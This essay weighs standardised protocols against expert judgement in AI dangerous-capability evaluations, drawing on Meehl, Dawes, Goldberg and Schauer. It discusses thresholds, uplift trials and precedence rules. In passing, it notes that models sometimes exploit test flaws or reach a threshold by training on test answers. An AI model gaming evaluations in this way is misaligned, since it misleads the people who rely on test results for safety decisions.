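# Should standardised protocols outrank expert judgement when AI systems are evaluated?

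## What it means for a protocol to outrank an expert

AI evaluation tests what artificial intelligence systems can do, how well they do it and what harm they could cause. AI companies evaluate their models before release, and government institutes and independent groups run their own tests. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, who may use it and what safeguards it needs. Evaluators rely partly on fixed procedures, such as an exam with an answer key, and partly on expert judgement, such as the opinion of a virologist who has spent a week questioning the model. When the two conflict, someone has to decide which takes precedence.

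One answer is that the procedure should decide, another is that the expert should, and a third is that evaluators should combine the two under rules written beforehand. Psychologists have debated a similar question since Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. They studied questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from their work.

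A protocol is a procedure fixed in advance that specifies what to observe, how to score it and what follows from the score. Expert judgement is a conclusion a knowledgeable person reaches by weighing the evidence without a fixed scoring rule. A protocol outranks an expert when its result stands even if the expert disagrees.

AI testers often use the word "protocol" more narrowly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union cooperate on testing methods, has published a guide for outside testers called *Best Practice*. In the guide, an evaluation protocol covers the operational steps of choosing items, formatting prompts, querying the model and scoring the output. The guide excludes the interpretation of results. An evaluator could therefore follow every line of it and still have no rule for what a given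 score obliges anyone to do, which is where protocols and experts conflict.

### The main kinds of AI evaluation

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists three main methods for evaluating the misuse of AI in weapons and cyberattacks: automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials.

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software grades, with no person judging each answer. It is cheap to run and tests every model on the same tasks. Benchmarks also become saturated, which means the strongest models all score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them.

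Rubric grading handles open-ended work, such as a laboratory plan, that has many acceptable answers. Domain experts write a rubric, a list of criteria with points or levels, and human graders or another AI model apply it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that a grader is needed whenever the criteria have no mathematical definition and nobody has labelled the right answers beforehand.

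In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model, changing tactics as they go. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that the exercise usually ends as soon as harmful text appears, and that the reports rarely measure what a motivated person could have managed with an ordinary web search.

In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with the usual tools. The uplift is the difference in how well the two groups do. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, researchers have moved quickly from qualitative demonstrations to randomised controlled trials, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

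A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in a developer's policy, at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. The tests above provide evidence on whether a model has reached it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and for a model that reaches "Critical" it requires such safeguards during development as well. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of the company's approach. Other large developers also have thresholds, but they differ a good deal in how they define and test for them.

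### Collecting evidence and combining it

In every evaluation, evaluators collect evidence and then combine it into a conclusion, though people tend to treat these two steps as one. Mechanical combination uses a formula or rule, so the same input leads to the same outcome every time, as Vrieze (2016) puts it in the lecture notes *Clinstix*. The alternative is for evaluators to combine the evidence in their heads. If somebody raises the formula's answer because it feels too low, the same input is no longer guaranteed to lead to the same outcome, and the conclusion rests on judgement again.

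In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish the kind of data used in a prediction from the way the data are combined. Critics had persistently confused the two, assuming that anyone who favoured formulas must think test scores better than interviews. But a clinician can read test scores by feel, and a clerk can feed a clinician's impressions into an equation. One of Grove and Meehl's examples is a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Most of its 30 items involved clinical judgement, including whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, and the scale used fixed numerical weights to combine them into a forecast.

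Since each step can follow a rule or rest on judgement, four arrangements are possible, and AI evaluators use all of them.

A developer can give a model a multiple-choice biology exam, count the correct answers and compare the total with a cutoff. Both the counting and the comparison follow a rule. xAI's 2025 risk management framework came close to this by setting thresholds on public benchmark scores. People use judgement when they choose the questions and the cutoff, but not after the exam has started.

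Evaluators can also collect evidence largely by set procedures and then use judgement to weigh it. For biological risk alone, one Anthropic system card (the document a developer publishes alongside a model) lists long-form virology tasks, several benchmarks, an uplift trial and two rounds of red-teaming. No formula for combining such results is in common use. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "judged" another model, Mythos 5.1, able to help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but not able to replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

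In the reverse arrangement, people collect the evidence and a formula combines it. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put any question they like to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical formula then turns the votes into a ranking. A safety evaluation could work the same way: ten virologists would probe a model however they see fit and each rate it from 0 to 100, and the evaluator would take the mean.

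Finally, judgement can govern both steps, as when a red team picks its own attacks, talks over what it found and writes a verdict.

The phrase "protocol versus expert" obscures the work that experts still do under a protocol. A virologist who no longer makes the final decision on whether a model is dangerous may still write the exam questions, grade the answers and supply the ratings that the formula combines. Reviews of studies comparing formulas with experts suggest that this division suits people, who gather information well but combine it less well, according to *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013).

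The border between the steps is blurry. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) define the contrast as one between ways of combining data, whatever its source, but concede that an expert's overall impression might be another input for the formula or might already combine data. A red-teamer who reports that a model "troubleshoots like a good postdoc" has summarised dozens of exchanges before anyone enters a number.

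### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements, or different evaluators, give the same result. Validity is how well a measurement captures what matters for the decision it is used to make. A virology exam is reliable if it gives the same model the same score, within a point, on every run. But if the exam only tests textbook facts, the score is a poor guide for a decision that depends on whether the model can talk a novice through a failed experiment.

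The *Best Practice* guide further divides validity into construct validity, which is whether a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure, and external validity, which is whether results from test conditions carry over to the real world. Expert judgement must also be valid and reliable. A specialist who would have rated a model 65 last week and rates it 78 today, on the same evidence, has a reliability problem, and at least one of those ratings is wrong.

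### A score of 62 and an opinion of 78

Suppose a developer tests its models for dangerous biological capability on a scale from 0 to 100. Under its policy, a model that reaches 70 needs stronger safeguards before release. A new model scores 62. An experienced specialist who has worked with the model for several weeks thinks the score is too low and would put it at 78.

Either figure could be wrong for ordinary reasons. The *Best Practice* guide warns that evaluators underestimate models when they do too little capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do. A model may also lose points by refusing some of the tasks. The score can be too high as well, since models sometimes find the answers online or exploit a flaw in the test. The specialist may have seen the model solve a problem that the test leaves out, but she may also have given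 too much weight to one brilliant session or supplied more of the skill herself than she noticed.

If the developer relies on the 62 and the specialist was right, it releases a model that can give real help with a weapon, without the safeguards its own policy requires. The result could be mass casualties. A company that hosts its own model can at least tighten the filters or withdraw access once it learns of the mistake. Zhang stresses that the developer can do neither with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download.

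If the developer acts on the 78 and the test was right, it delays a release and restricts a model unnecessarily, mostly to the detriment of legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a similar harm. Fable 5's filter had been diverting harmless biology questions to a less capable model, and Anthropic retrained it to let many more of them through.

Suppose *p* is the probability that the model is at 70 or above, *M* is how bad it would be to miss a dangerous model, and *F* is how bad a false alarm would be. Adding the safeguards is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 5 per cent, so the developer has reason to add the safeguards even if it thinks the specialist is probably wrong, as long as it gives her more than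 a 5 per cent chance of being right.

This calculation favours whichever source raises the alarm, whether expert or test, because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. If the test gave 78 and the specialist said 62, it would favour the test. Anyone using it also risks counting that imbalance twice, because the people who set the threshold at 70 may have set it low to leave a margin for error.

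### Four precedence rules

A developer that uses both a protocol and an expert still needs a precedence rule, meaning a rule on which source prevails, or how much each counts, when they disagree. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with dental school admissions. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well and the dean's committee predicts that he will do poorly, the school cannot both admit him and reject him. A developer has somewhat more room, since it can run further tests, but on the day of release the stronger safeguards are either in place or they are not. The argument proves less than Grove and Meehl wanted, because it shows that a developer needs a precedence rule but not which one to pick.

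The strictest rule is that the protocol always prevails. The score of 62 stands, the policy requires no extra safeguards, and the specialist can only press for a better test next time. *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* (Skeem and Monahan, 2011) describes an example from forensic psychology, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which assessors use to estimate how likely a person is to become violent. The assessment ends once they have the score, and the guide's developers wanted it to replace professional judgement completely.

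A softer rule lets the protocol prevail unless someone justifies an override, which is a decision by an authorised person to set aside the result in a particular case. The 62 stands unless the specialist can persuade whoever holds that power. The effect of the rule depends largely on what counts as a justification. A recorded session in which the model does something the test never asked for is a better justification than a strong feeling. The developers of two other violence instruments advise a professional review of the score, arguing that a standard form will never include a rare but important fact. Skeem and Monahan add that clinicians may identify facts as "rare" too often.

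A weighing rule counts both figures. If the specialist's opinion has weight *w* and the test has the rest, the result is 62 + 16*w*, which reaches 70 when *w* is one half, so the outcome depends on the weight. If the developer fixed the weight last year, the rule is a mechanical combination with the expert's rating as one input, but anyone who sets the weight after seeing both numbers is choosing which one prevails.

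At the far end, the protocol is only advisory. The specialist, or a committee, treats the 62 as one piece of evidence and can still conclude that the model is over the line. The HCR-20, another instrument for assessing violence risk, works like this. It fixes which risk factors to score and how, but its developers saw little sense in adding up the scores and allowed an assessor to call someone high-risk because of a single factor.

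Under an advisory rule, someone other than the expert may make the final decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes an internal group of safety leaders that reviews the safeguards and may recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. The company's leadership then decides, so the experts' judgement is also advisory.

A rule can also treat high and low scores differently. Virginia's law on the civil commitment of sexually violent predators, as Skeem and Monahan described it in 2011, named a specific instrument and a cutoff score. A case that scored below the cutoff went no further, while one that reached it only moved to the next stage. An AI developer worried mainly about misses could do the reverse, with a score of 70 or more triggering the safeguards automatically. Experts could add safeguards below that line but never remove them above it.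 The specialist's 78 would then prevail over the test's 62, but if the scores were swapped, the test would prevail.

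## The case for letting the protocol decide

The best-known defenders of choosing formulas over expert judgement are the psychologists Paul Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust and the philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout. They hold that when a formula has a good record on some kind of decision, its answer should stand even if an expert disagrees in a particular case. Experts still choose what to measure, and Dawes and colleagues urge them to work on improving the formula instead of adjusting each prediction themselves.

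These writers were arguing about parole boards, admissions committees and psychiatric clinics, not AI evaluation. In those settings, researchers could wait and see who was right.

### The comparisons since 1954

Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies that compared a formula's predictions with people's. By Grove and Meehl's later count, the formula did at least as well in all of them. Meehl had originally scored one study for the clinicians, but its statistics were inflated and he should have called it a tie.

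Many of these formulas were crude. In the earliest comparison, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted, for 3,000 Illinois parolees, how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in each prisoner's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this tally at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

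In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades using an aptitude score, the school record, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation that used only the aptitude score and the school record did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. A 1941 scale for predicting response to electroshock therapy picked out 85 per cent of the patients who did not improve, while the hospital's psychiatrists picked out 49 per cent.

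Meehl's book prompted many more such studies, and in 1989 Dawes, Faust and Meehl summarised the evidence for a general scientific readership in *Science*. William Grove and four colleagues then did a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, and published it in full in 2000. They looked for English-language studies since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or health and reported the accuracy of at least one human and one mechanical prediction. Both methods had to cover the same individuals, and the clinicians had to have at least as much information as the formula. Grove's team found 136 studies containing 617 comparisons, and took the median difference within each study so that a study with dozens of comparisons would not dominate the results.

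On average, the mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6 to 16 per cent. Grove and Meehl's often-quoted tally of 64 studies for the formula, 64 ties and 8 for the clinician corresponds to the 47 and 6 per cent figures, which most favour the formula. They counted a difference as decisive if it was at least as large as the gap between 50 and 60 per cent correct.

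The studies covered medical and psychiatric diagnosis, response to treatment, success in training and work, adjustment to prison or the army, parole violations, violence and bankruptcy. Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues' *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) examined 67 studies, from 56 years of research, of predictions by mental health practitioners. In the most rigorous of these studies, statistical methods were 13 per cent more accurate. The advantage varied with the kind of prediction, the setting, the formula and the amount of information available.

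So the formula usually wins by a modest margin or ties. Grove and Meehl count ties in its favour because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. That saving matters to a hospital with thousands of patients, but an AI company deciding whether to release one model can easily afford the meeting. The company should be more interested in how seldom the experts clearly won.

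The formulas that beat the experts were often not very accurate either. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania, in which no rating by the parole interviewers correlated more than .06 with any outcome over the following year. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) A formula based on the type of offence, past convictions and violations of prison rules had a correlation of .22. When a dean heard that a formula for graduate admissions correlated .4 with later success and the admissions committee's ratings only .2, he replied that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that the formula still explained four times as much of the variation, and that nobody had shown the rest to be predictable. He was right to prefer the formula, but a protocol can be more accurate than the available experts and still not accurate enough to settle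 whether a potentially dangerous model is safe to release.

### Why simple rules do well

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argues that the formulas succeed because people are bad at combining information. His best example is a study of Hodgkin's disease, which was then untreatable. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, rated nine features of each and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the doctors' own ratings of the nine features did predict survival, though only modestly, so those ratings contained useful information that the doctors failed to carry into their overall ratings.

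Clinicians are less accurate than formulas partly because they are less consistent. A clinician gets bored, tired or distracted and may judge identical cases differently. This random variation can only reduce accuracy.

People also have to weigh things that have no common unit. A member of an admissions committee must decide how many exam points make up for a weaker school record, usually without knowing how much either varies among applicants or how well either predicts success. A formula sets the weights once, and even rough weights work well.

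Vivid details can also distort expert judgement. Dawes describes people who reject a formula because they once knew an exception to it, although one memorable person is much weaker evidence than data on hundreds. Interviews may have a similar effect by leading interviewers to give too much weight to charm, which a formula can leave out. Bishop and Trout (2002), in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, report that admissions and hiring officers predict less accurately after an unstructured interview than they would from the file alone.

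### Adding up with equal weights

Dawes asks how a committee should compare two applicants to graduate school. One has a score of 750 on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) and a grade average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. If the committee added the raw numbers, the exam score would far outweigh the grades, so it must first standardise each score by expressing it as a distance from the average in standard deviations.

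Suppose applicants' exam scores average 650, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 75. Their grades average 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Ann's exam score is 100 points above average, which is 100/75, or 1.33, standard deviations.

| Applicant | GRE, standardised | Grades, standardised | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +1.33 | −0.80 | +0.53 |
| Ben | +0.40 | +0.80 | +1.20 |

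With equal weights, Ben is ahead. Ann overtakes him only if the exam gets more than about 63 per cent of the total weight, so a committee debating whether to give it 40 or 60 per cent would choose Ben either way.

The same thing happens across whole groups of applicants. Suppose two cues, *X* and *Y*, are uncorrelated, and one formula counts *X* double while another counts *Y* double. The two formulas' scores still correlate at .80. If the cues correlate at .5, as grades and test scores might, the scores correlate at about .93. Near the best weights, accuracy barely changes as the weights move, as long as every cue counts in the right direction. Statisticians call this the flat maximum.

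Dawes tested equal weights on 111 psychology students at the University of Oregon, using exam scores, grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how the faculty would later rate them. The equal-weight sum correlated .48 with those ratings. Weights calculated from half of the students and tested on the other half did worse, at .38, because the best weights in a small sample partly reflect chance. The admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the later faculty ratings, although Dawes could make that comparison for only 23 students.

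With enough data, calculated weights can do much better than equal weights. Dawes thought they need 15 or 20 cases per cue before they do better. In Grove and Meehl's collection, formulas with calculated weights had the best results, while simple sums of raw scores did less well. Equal weighting is most useful when data are scarce, as they usually are when evaluating a new kind of AI system.

### A formula that imitates the expert

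In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) found that a formula built only from experts' judgements could be more accurate than the experts themselves. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights on those scores that best reproduced their ratings. He used the patients' actual diagnoses only to check the resulting models. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on. When he built the models from only a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 79 per cent of the comparisons.

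Goldberg's average figures show how this can happen. The best possible weighted sum of the 11 scores correlated .46 with the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's implicit weighting correlated .68 with that best sum, so a formula that applied the psychologist's weighting perfectly would correlate .31 (.68 × .46) with the diagnoses. But the psychologist's actual ratings correlated only .77 with that weighting, which lowers the figure to .24. Psychologists also noticed some real patterns that a weighted sum misses, which added a little under .05 and brought their correlation to about .28.

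The model is more accurate than the judge whenever *GR*(1 − *S*) is greater than *N*. Here *G* is the agreement between the judge's weighting and the best one, *R* is the accuracy of the best one, *S* is how consistently the judge applies their own weighting, and *N* is the accuracy they gain from other patterns. An expert with a lot of insight into unusual combinations would have a high *N* and beat the model. Goldberg chose a promising task for such experts, since clinicians believed that these profiles had to be read as complex patterns.

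Modelling individual psychologists raised the correlation with the diagnoses only slightly, from .28 to .31, while averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings raised it to .35. Replacing that average with a model of it did not help. Averaging had already removed much of the individual inconsistency. An AI developer with ten virologists available might therefore gain more from averaging their independent ratings than from modelling any one of them.

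Goldberg took his result to mean that experts have sensible policies but apply them unevenly. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan then tried something less flattering. They took data from Goldberg's study and others and built 10,000 formulas for each, choosing the weights at random but making sure that every cue counted in the right direction. Dawes gives the average correlations with the true outcomes:

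| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Calculated weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

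If random weights do about as well as the experts' own, the experts' weighting can't be what makes the models work. These judges contributed their knowledge of whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction. Someone also had to know which cues to collect, because random weights would not have made up for badly chosen ones.

### When a case feels exceptional

Many people accept that a formula is right more often in the long run but still refuse to follow it in the case in front of them. Bishop and Trout call it "epistemic masochism" to insist on a strategy you know is less reliable and harder to use. Grove and Meehl argue that the odds matter even in a single case, since any sane prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once would choose a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers over a revolver with five.

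Suppose a formula is right in 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases and an expert is right in 65, and that they disagree in 30. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. Since the formula is right in 10 more cases overall, it must be right in 20 of the disagreements and the expert in 10. If the expert knows only that she disagrees with the formula, she should expect to be wrong two times out of three.

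She could do better if she could tell which ten cases were hers. According to Bishop and Trout, a feeling of certainty is a poor guide. They cite an experiment in which people gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had correctly named the more common cause of death, and were right only 73 per cent of the time. Scientists have been overconfident within their own fields too. But this evidence is about confidence in general, and some experts may still be able to recognise a real exception. Finding out requires evidence of how experts do when they have the power to override.

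Dawes also thinks exceptions can be unfair. If a department admits someone with low scores because of a special talent, it turns away someone with higher scores whose talents nobody looked for. He tested this at Oregon by telling his colleagues that they would see only applicants above a cutoff, then secretly including some below it who had particular strengths. Dawes and colleagues recount that nobody noticed, and that none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. There was always someone above the cutoff with a comparable strength.

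Bishop and Trout advise settling on a policy in advance. They compare the expert to an alcoholic, who does better to stay out of the bar than to sit there rehearsing reasons not to drink. They allow exceptions, including broken-leg cases, where the formula ignores a rare and decisive fact. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, they permit people to depart from a rule if they have a theory that explains both why it usually works and why it would fail in the case at hand, or if nobody has tested the rule on the relevant kind of case.

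For AI evaluators, this last exception could apply so often that the rule rarely would. A developer could argue, often with some justification, that almost any new model is a kind of system on which nobody has tested the protocol. Bishop and Trout's argument is strongest for a protocol that has already proved accurate on similar models.

### Objections to the studies

Dawes says that the best individual experts did not do much better, in reply to critics who have often said that the researchers picked weak ones. None of Goldberg's 29 psychologists was more accurate than the formula with calculated weights. In a study of bankruptcy prediction, only nine of 43 bank loan officers did better than a single number, the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities. Grove and Meehl found that neither experience nor training made much difference to how well people did against formulas. A brilliant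 judge may still exist, but nobody should claim to be one without a record of predictions to prove it. The same standard would apply to a red-teamer who thinks a benchmark has underrated a model.

Critics also object that the studies cover an arbitrary set of tasks. Nobody has randomly sampled the predictions that experts make, so there might be whole fields where judgement is better. Dawes and colleagues answer that critics keep suggesting such fields without finding any. The eight studies that favoured clinicians in the meta-analysis had no obvious features in common. Dawes admits, however, that researchers mostly studied short-term outcomes such as grades and diagnoses, because studying anything else was rarely feasible. He sees no reason to expect experts to do relatively better on distant or more important outcomes. That is a fair reply to a critic who has no evidence, but it doesn't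 show whether protocols would outperform experts in assessing weapons risk.

In most of the studies in the meta-analysis, clinicians had more information than the formula. This counters the objection that sounds most damaging, which is that researchers handicapped the experts by withholding information, especially details that are hard to quantify. Bishop and Trout, in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, add that a formula can use impressions too, citing one for predicting the length of hospital stays that included the clinician's rating of how well patients understood their own condition.

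Medicine provides some exceptions. Dawes and colleagues cite a study in which an intensive care specialist who had examined the patients predicted outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system. They suspect that the specialist noticed things at the bedside that the system left out. They also note that its successor, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than doctors did. This shows that designers can improve a formula by learning what experts see. But that doesn't help someone who has to decide today with the old version, and an evaluator with an outdated AI benchmark may be in that position.

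Most of these studies measure accuracy by correlation, which shows how well a method ranks cases. Two critics objected that this ignores how much worse some mistakes are than others, and their objection deserves more attention than it got. Dawes replied that most social choices involve picking the best candidates from a group, which requires a good ranking. But a developer applying a capability threshold needs to know whether one model is above the line. A test could rank ten models perfectly and still have its cutoff in the wrong place, and a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

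### What the argument assumes

The argument so far depends on somebody eventually finding out what happened, such as whether the parolee reoffended or the firm went bankrupt. Without those outcomes, nobody can calculate the best weights or show that the formula is more accurate than the expert.

Dawes thought formulas could still be useful in such cases, and gave the example of a dispute over which bullets the Denver police should use. Policymakers named three criteria: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each, and because the policymakers could not agree on the weights, the researchers made them equal. The bullet chosen this way had more stopping power and less risk of injury than the old one, and all sides accepted it. Evaluators could copy this orderly procedure, but the case is not evidence that the formula predicted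 anything better than the experts would have. The choice of weights also mattered less than it might have, because any sensible weights would have led to one of the eight bullets that were not plainly worse than some other bullet.

The cues also have to be relevant, and each has to point in a constant direction, so that higher grades, for example, are a good sign whatever the exam score. AI test results can break this condition. A low score on a biology test normally suggests that a model is less dangerous, but if the model refused half of the questions, the same score is weak evidence of what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. A protocol that adds up such scores would repeat this error every time.

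Finally, the relationship between cues and outcomes has to stay stable, or change slowly enough for someone to notice. Dawes and colleagues reject the complaint that formulas are rigid, because people can update them as results come in. They cite a study of 82 law schools in which a statistician predicted students' performance from test scores and college grades. He adjusted each school's weights towards the average for all the schools, and the adjusted weights generally predicted new results better than either the school's own weights from the previous year or the overall average. But he had three years of results to work with. If a new generation of AI models arrives before anyone knows how well last year's test predicted real harm, the test's designers can change the weights, but they have no results they can use to check whether the new weights are better.

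## The case for letting the expert decide

If the expert decides, the specialist's 78 overrides the test's 62. Hardly anyone argues that experts should always have the final say, and some of the best arguments for expert judgement come from people who usually preferred rules, including Meehl.

### The broken leg

In Meehl's example, a formula gives a man a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula.

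Broken legs are so rare that a sample of several hundred filmgoers might not include one. Without such cases, nobody can calculate how much weight the formula should give a broken leg, so somebody would have to set the weight by judgement. There are also a great many other rare events, such as burst pipes, power cuts and food poisoning. If there are 1,000 such facts, all independent and each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true tonight, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. Adding 100 of them to the formula only reduces the chance of an unlisted one to 8.6 per cent.

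A list of exceptions would need its own exceptions, since a man with a broken leg might still go to the cinema if he directed the film. People can handle these cases without a list because they understand why someone goes to the cinema and what would stop him.

Something similar can happen in AI evaluation. Suppose the specialist reads the transcripts behind the score of 62 and finds that a database the model needed was offline for a third of the questions, and that the grading software marked those answers wrong. Nobody had written a rule for that, and although someone can add one now, the next problem will probably be a different one.

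Defenders of formulas can accept all of this. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout claim only that formulas do at least as well as experts "when based on the same evidence". One of their examples is a formula that predicts the auction price of mature red Bordeaux better than expert tasters do. A merchant who knows that a particular case of wine spent August in a hot garage should still ignore the formula for that case, because it leaves out how the wine was stored.

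But clinicians had extra information in most of the studies in Grove's meta-analysis, and they still seldom predicted better than the statistical methods. Either few of their extra facts were as decisive as a broken leg, or they could not tell which ones were. A broken leg is convincing because anyone can look at the X-ray and it obviously keeps a person from going out. The offline database is convincing for the same reasons, and even a colleague who had never used the model would be convinced after reading the error log. A specialist's sense that the model is "better than its score" has neither advantage. So Meehl's example only supports letting experts point to facts that other people can check, not letting them decide.

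### Why rules give wrong answers

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) gives a more general reason to expect protocols to go wrong. He describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even in cases where it fails to serve its purpose. For example, a minimum driving age of sixteen is supposed to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. In Schauer's terms, the rule is over-inclusive because it bars some 15-year-olds who would drive carefully, and under-inclusive because it allows some adults who don't. Even a rule that seems to fit perfectly may fail in circumstances that its writers could not have imagined.

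A capability threshold has the same weakness as an age limit, because the test score is a proxy for dangerous ability, much as age is for responsibility. If the threshold is 70, a model trained on the test answers might reach it without having the ability, and a model that could do real damage might score 62.

A developer could treat the threshold as a rule of thumb and drop it whenever following it wouldn't serve its purpose. On Schauer's account, the threshold would then no longer be a rule, since a rule has to give people a reason to follow it even when the result looks wrong. Following rules in this way can produce absurd results. In *United States v. Locke*, a badly drafted statute required people to file a document "before December 31". The plaintiffs filed on December 31, and the Supreme Court held them to the literal deadline. A developer that wants its protocol to be binding has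 to accept some results like this.

Schauer thinks it is often worth accepting a rule's mistakes, because someone who is free to correct them will also overturn some of the rule's right answers. If following the rule leads to six mistakes in a thousand decisions and judging each case leads to ten, people should prefer the rule, even if each of the six looks avoidable.

He adds that the harm from mistakes matters as well as their number, and for AI evaluation this could reverse the result. Suppose again that a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If the protocol's six mistakes are all missed dangers, they do as much harm as 114 false alarms. If the expert's ten are two missed dangers and eight false alarms, they do as much harm as 46. Nobody knows whether real experts' mistakes follow this pattern, but counting errors is not enough to show which method is safer.

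Schauer's other main reason concerns power. He imagines a police officer who wants to conduct electronic surveillance without the court order the law requires. The officer may be right that it would prevent serious crimes and do no harm, but Schauer would still be reluctant to let police officers decide when the requirement applies. The US Constitution requires senators to be at least 30, and Congress may not raise the age to 35 by itself, even if 35 would better ensure maturity. In the same way, a specialist who thinks a threshold of 70 is too high can campaign to lower it but can't lower it herself on the day of release.

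Rules also help people who doubt their own judgement. Schauer argues that someone who expects to underestimate how often she is wrong may reasonably commit to a rule in advance.

He thinks that whether rules are better depends on who would otherwise decide and what mistakes they would make. The answer also depends on whose position one takes. The person who writes a safety policy has good reason to want evaluators to follow it even when they disagree, but an evaluator who is sure that a dangerous model is about to be released has good reason not to follow it.

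As Schauer describes them, American courts take a middle course and treat a rule as a strong presumption. They follow it unless there is a very powerful reason not to, and a judge cannot decide the presumption counts for nothing in a particular case. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered, although the will and the ordinary rules of inheritance entitled him to the money. For a long time, most other courts would have let him inherit.

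But a judge can't know whether there is a powerful reason without considering everything, and then the rule saves her no work. Schauer tentatively suggests that a quick look is enough, so the judge responds to an obvious exception but doesn't search for one. That may suit a busy court, but it seems wrong for a test of dangerous capabilities, where the developer ought to want somebody to search for exceptions.

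Radin (1991) objected in *Presumptive Positivism and Trivial Cases*, a reply published alongside Schauer's article, that presumptions of this kind prevail mainly in trivial cases. Schauer was inclined to agree, in the sense that rules tend to win when the stakes are small, when the other considerations are evenly balanced or when the judge cares most about having a rule. This helps the case for expert judgement, because whether a model could help someone start an epidemic is not a trivial question, and a protocol with only presumptive force might give way in the decisions it was written for. Anyone who wants the protocol to hold in those decisions needs to defend something stricter than a presumption.

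### What firefighters and nurses notice

These arguments show that protocols will sometimes be wrong, but not that experts can tell when. The most encouraging evidence that they can comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, who studies how experienced people make decisions at work.

In the 1980s, Klein and two colleagues studied commanders of firefighting crews, who have no time to list and compare their options. The commanders usually considered only one option, not two as the researchers had expected. A commander would recognise the kind of fire, think of a plausible response and imagine carrying it out. If it seemed likely to work, the crew did it. If not, the commander adjusted it or went on to the next idea. More than a decade of experience helped the commanders anticipate how flames would spread and notice when a house was about to collapse. Later studies found that military commanders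 and managers of offshore oil installations made decisions in the same way.

Two other researchers in this tradition, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter, interviewed nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. When the researchers took them through particular cases in detail, the nurses identified a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

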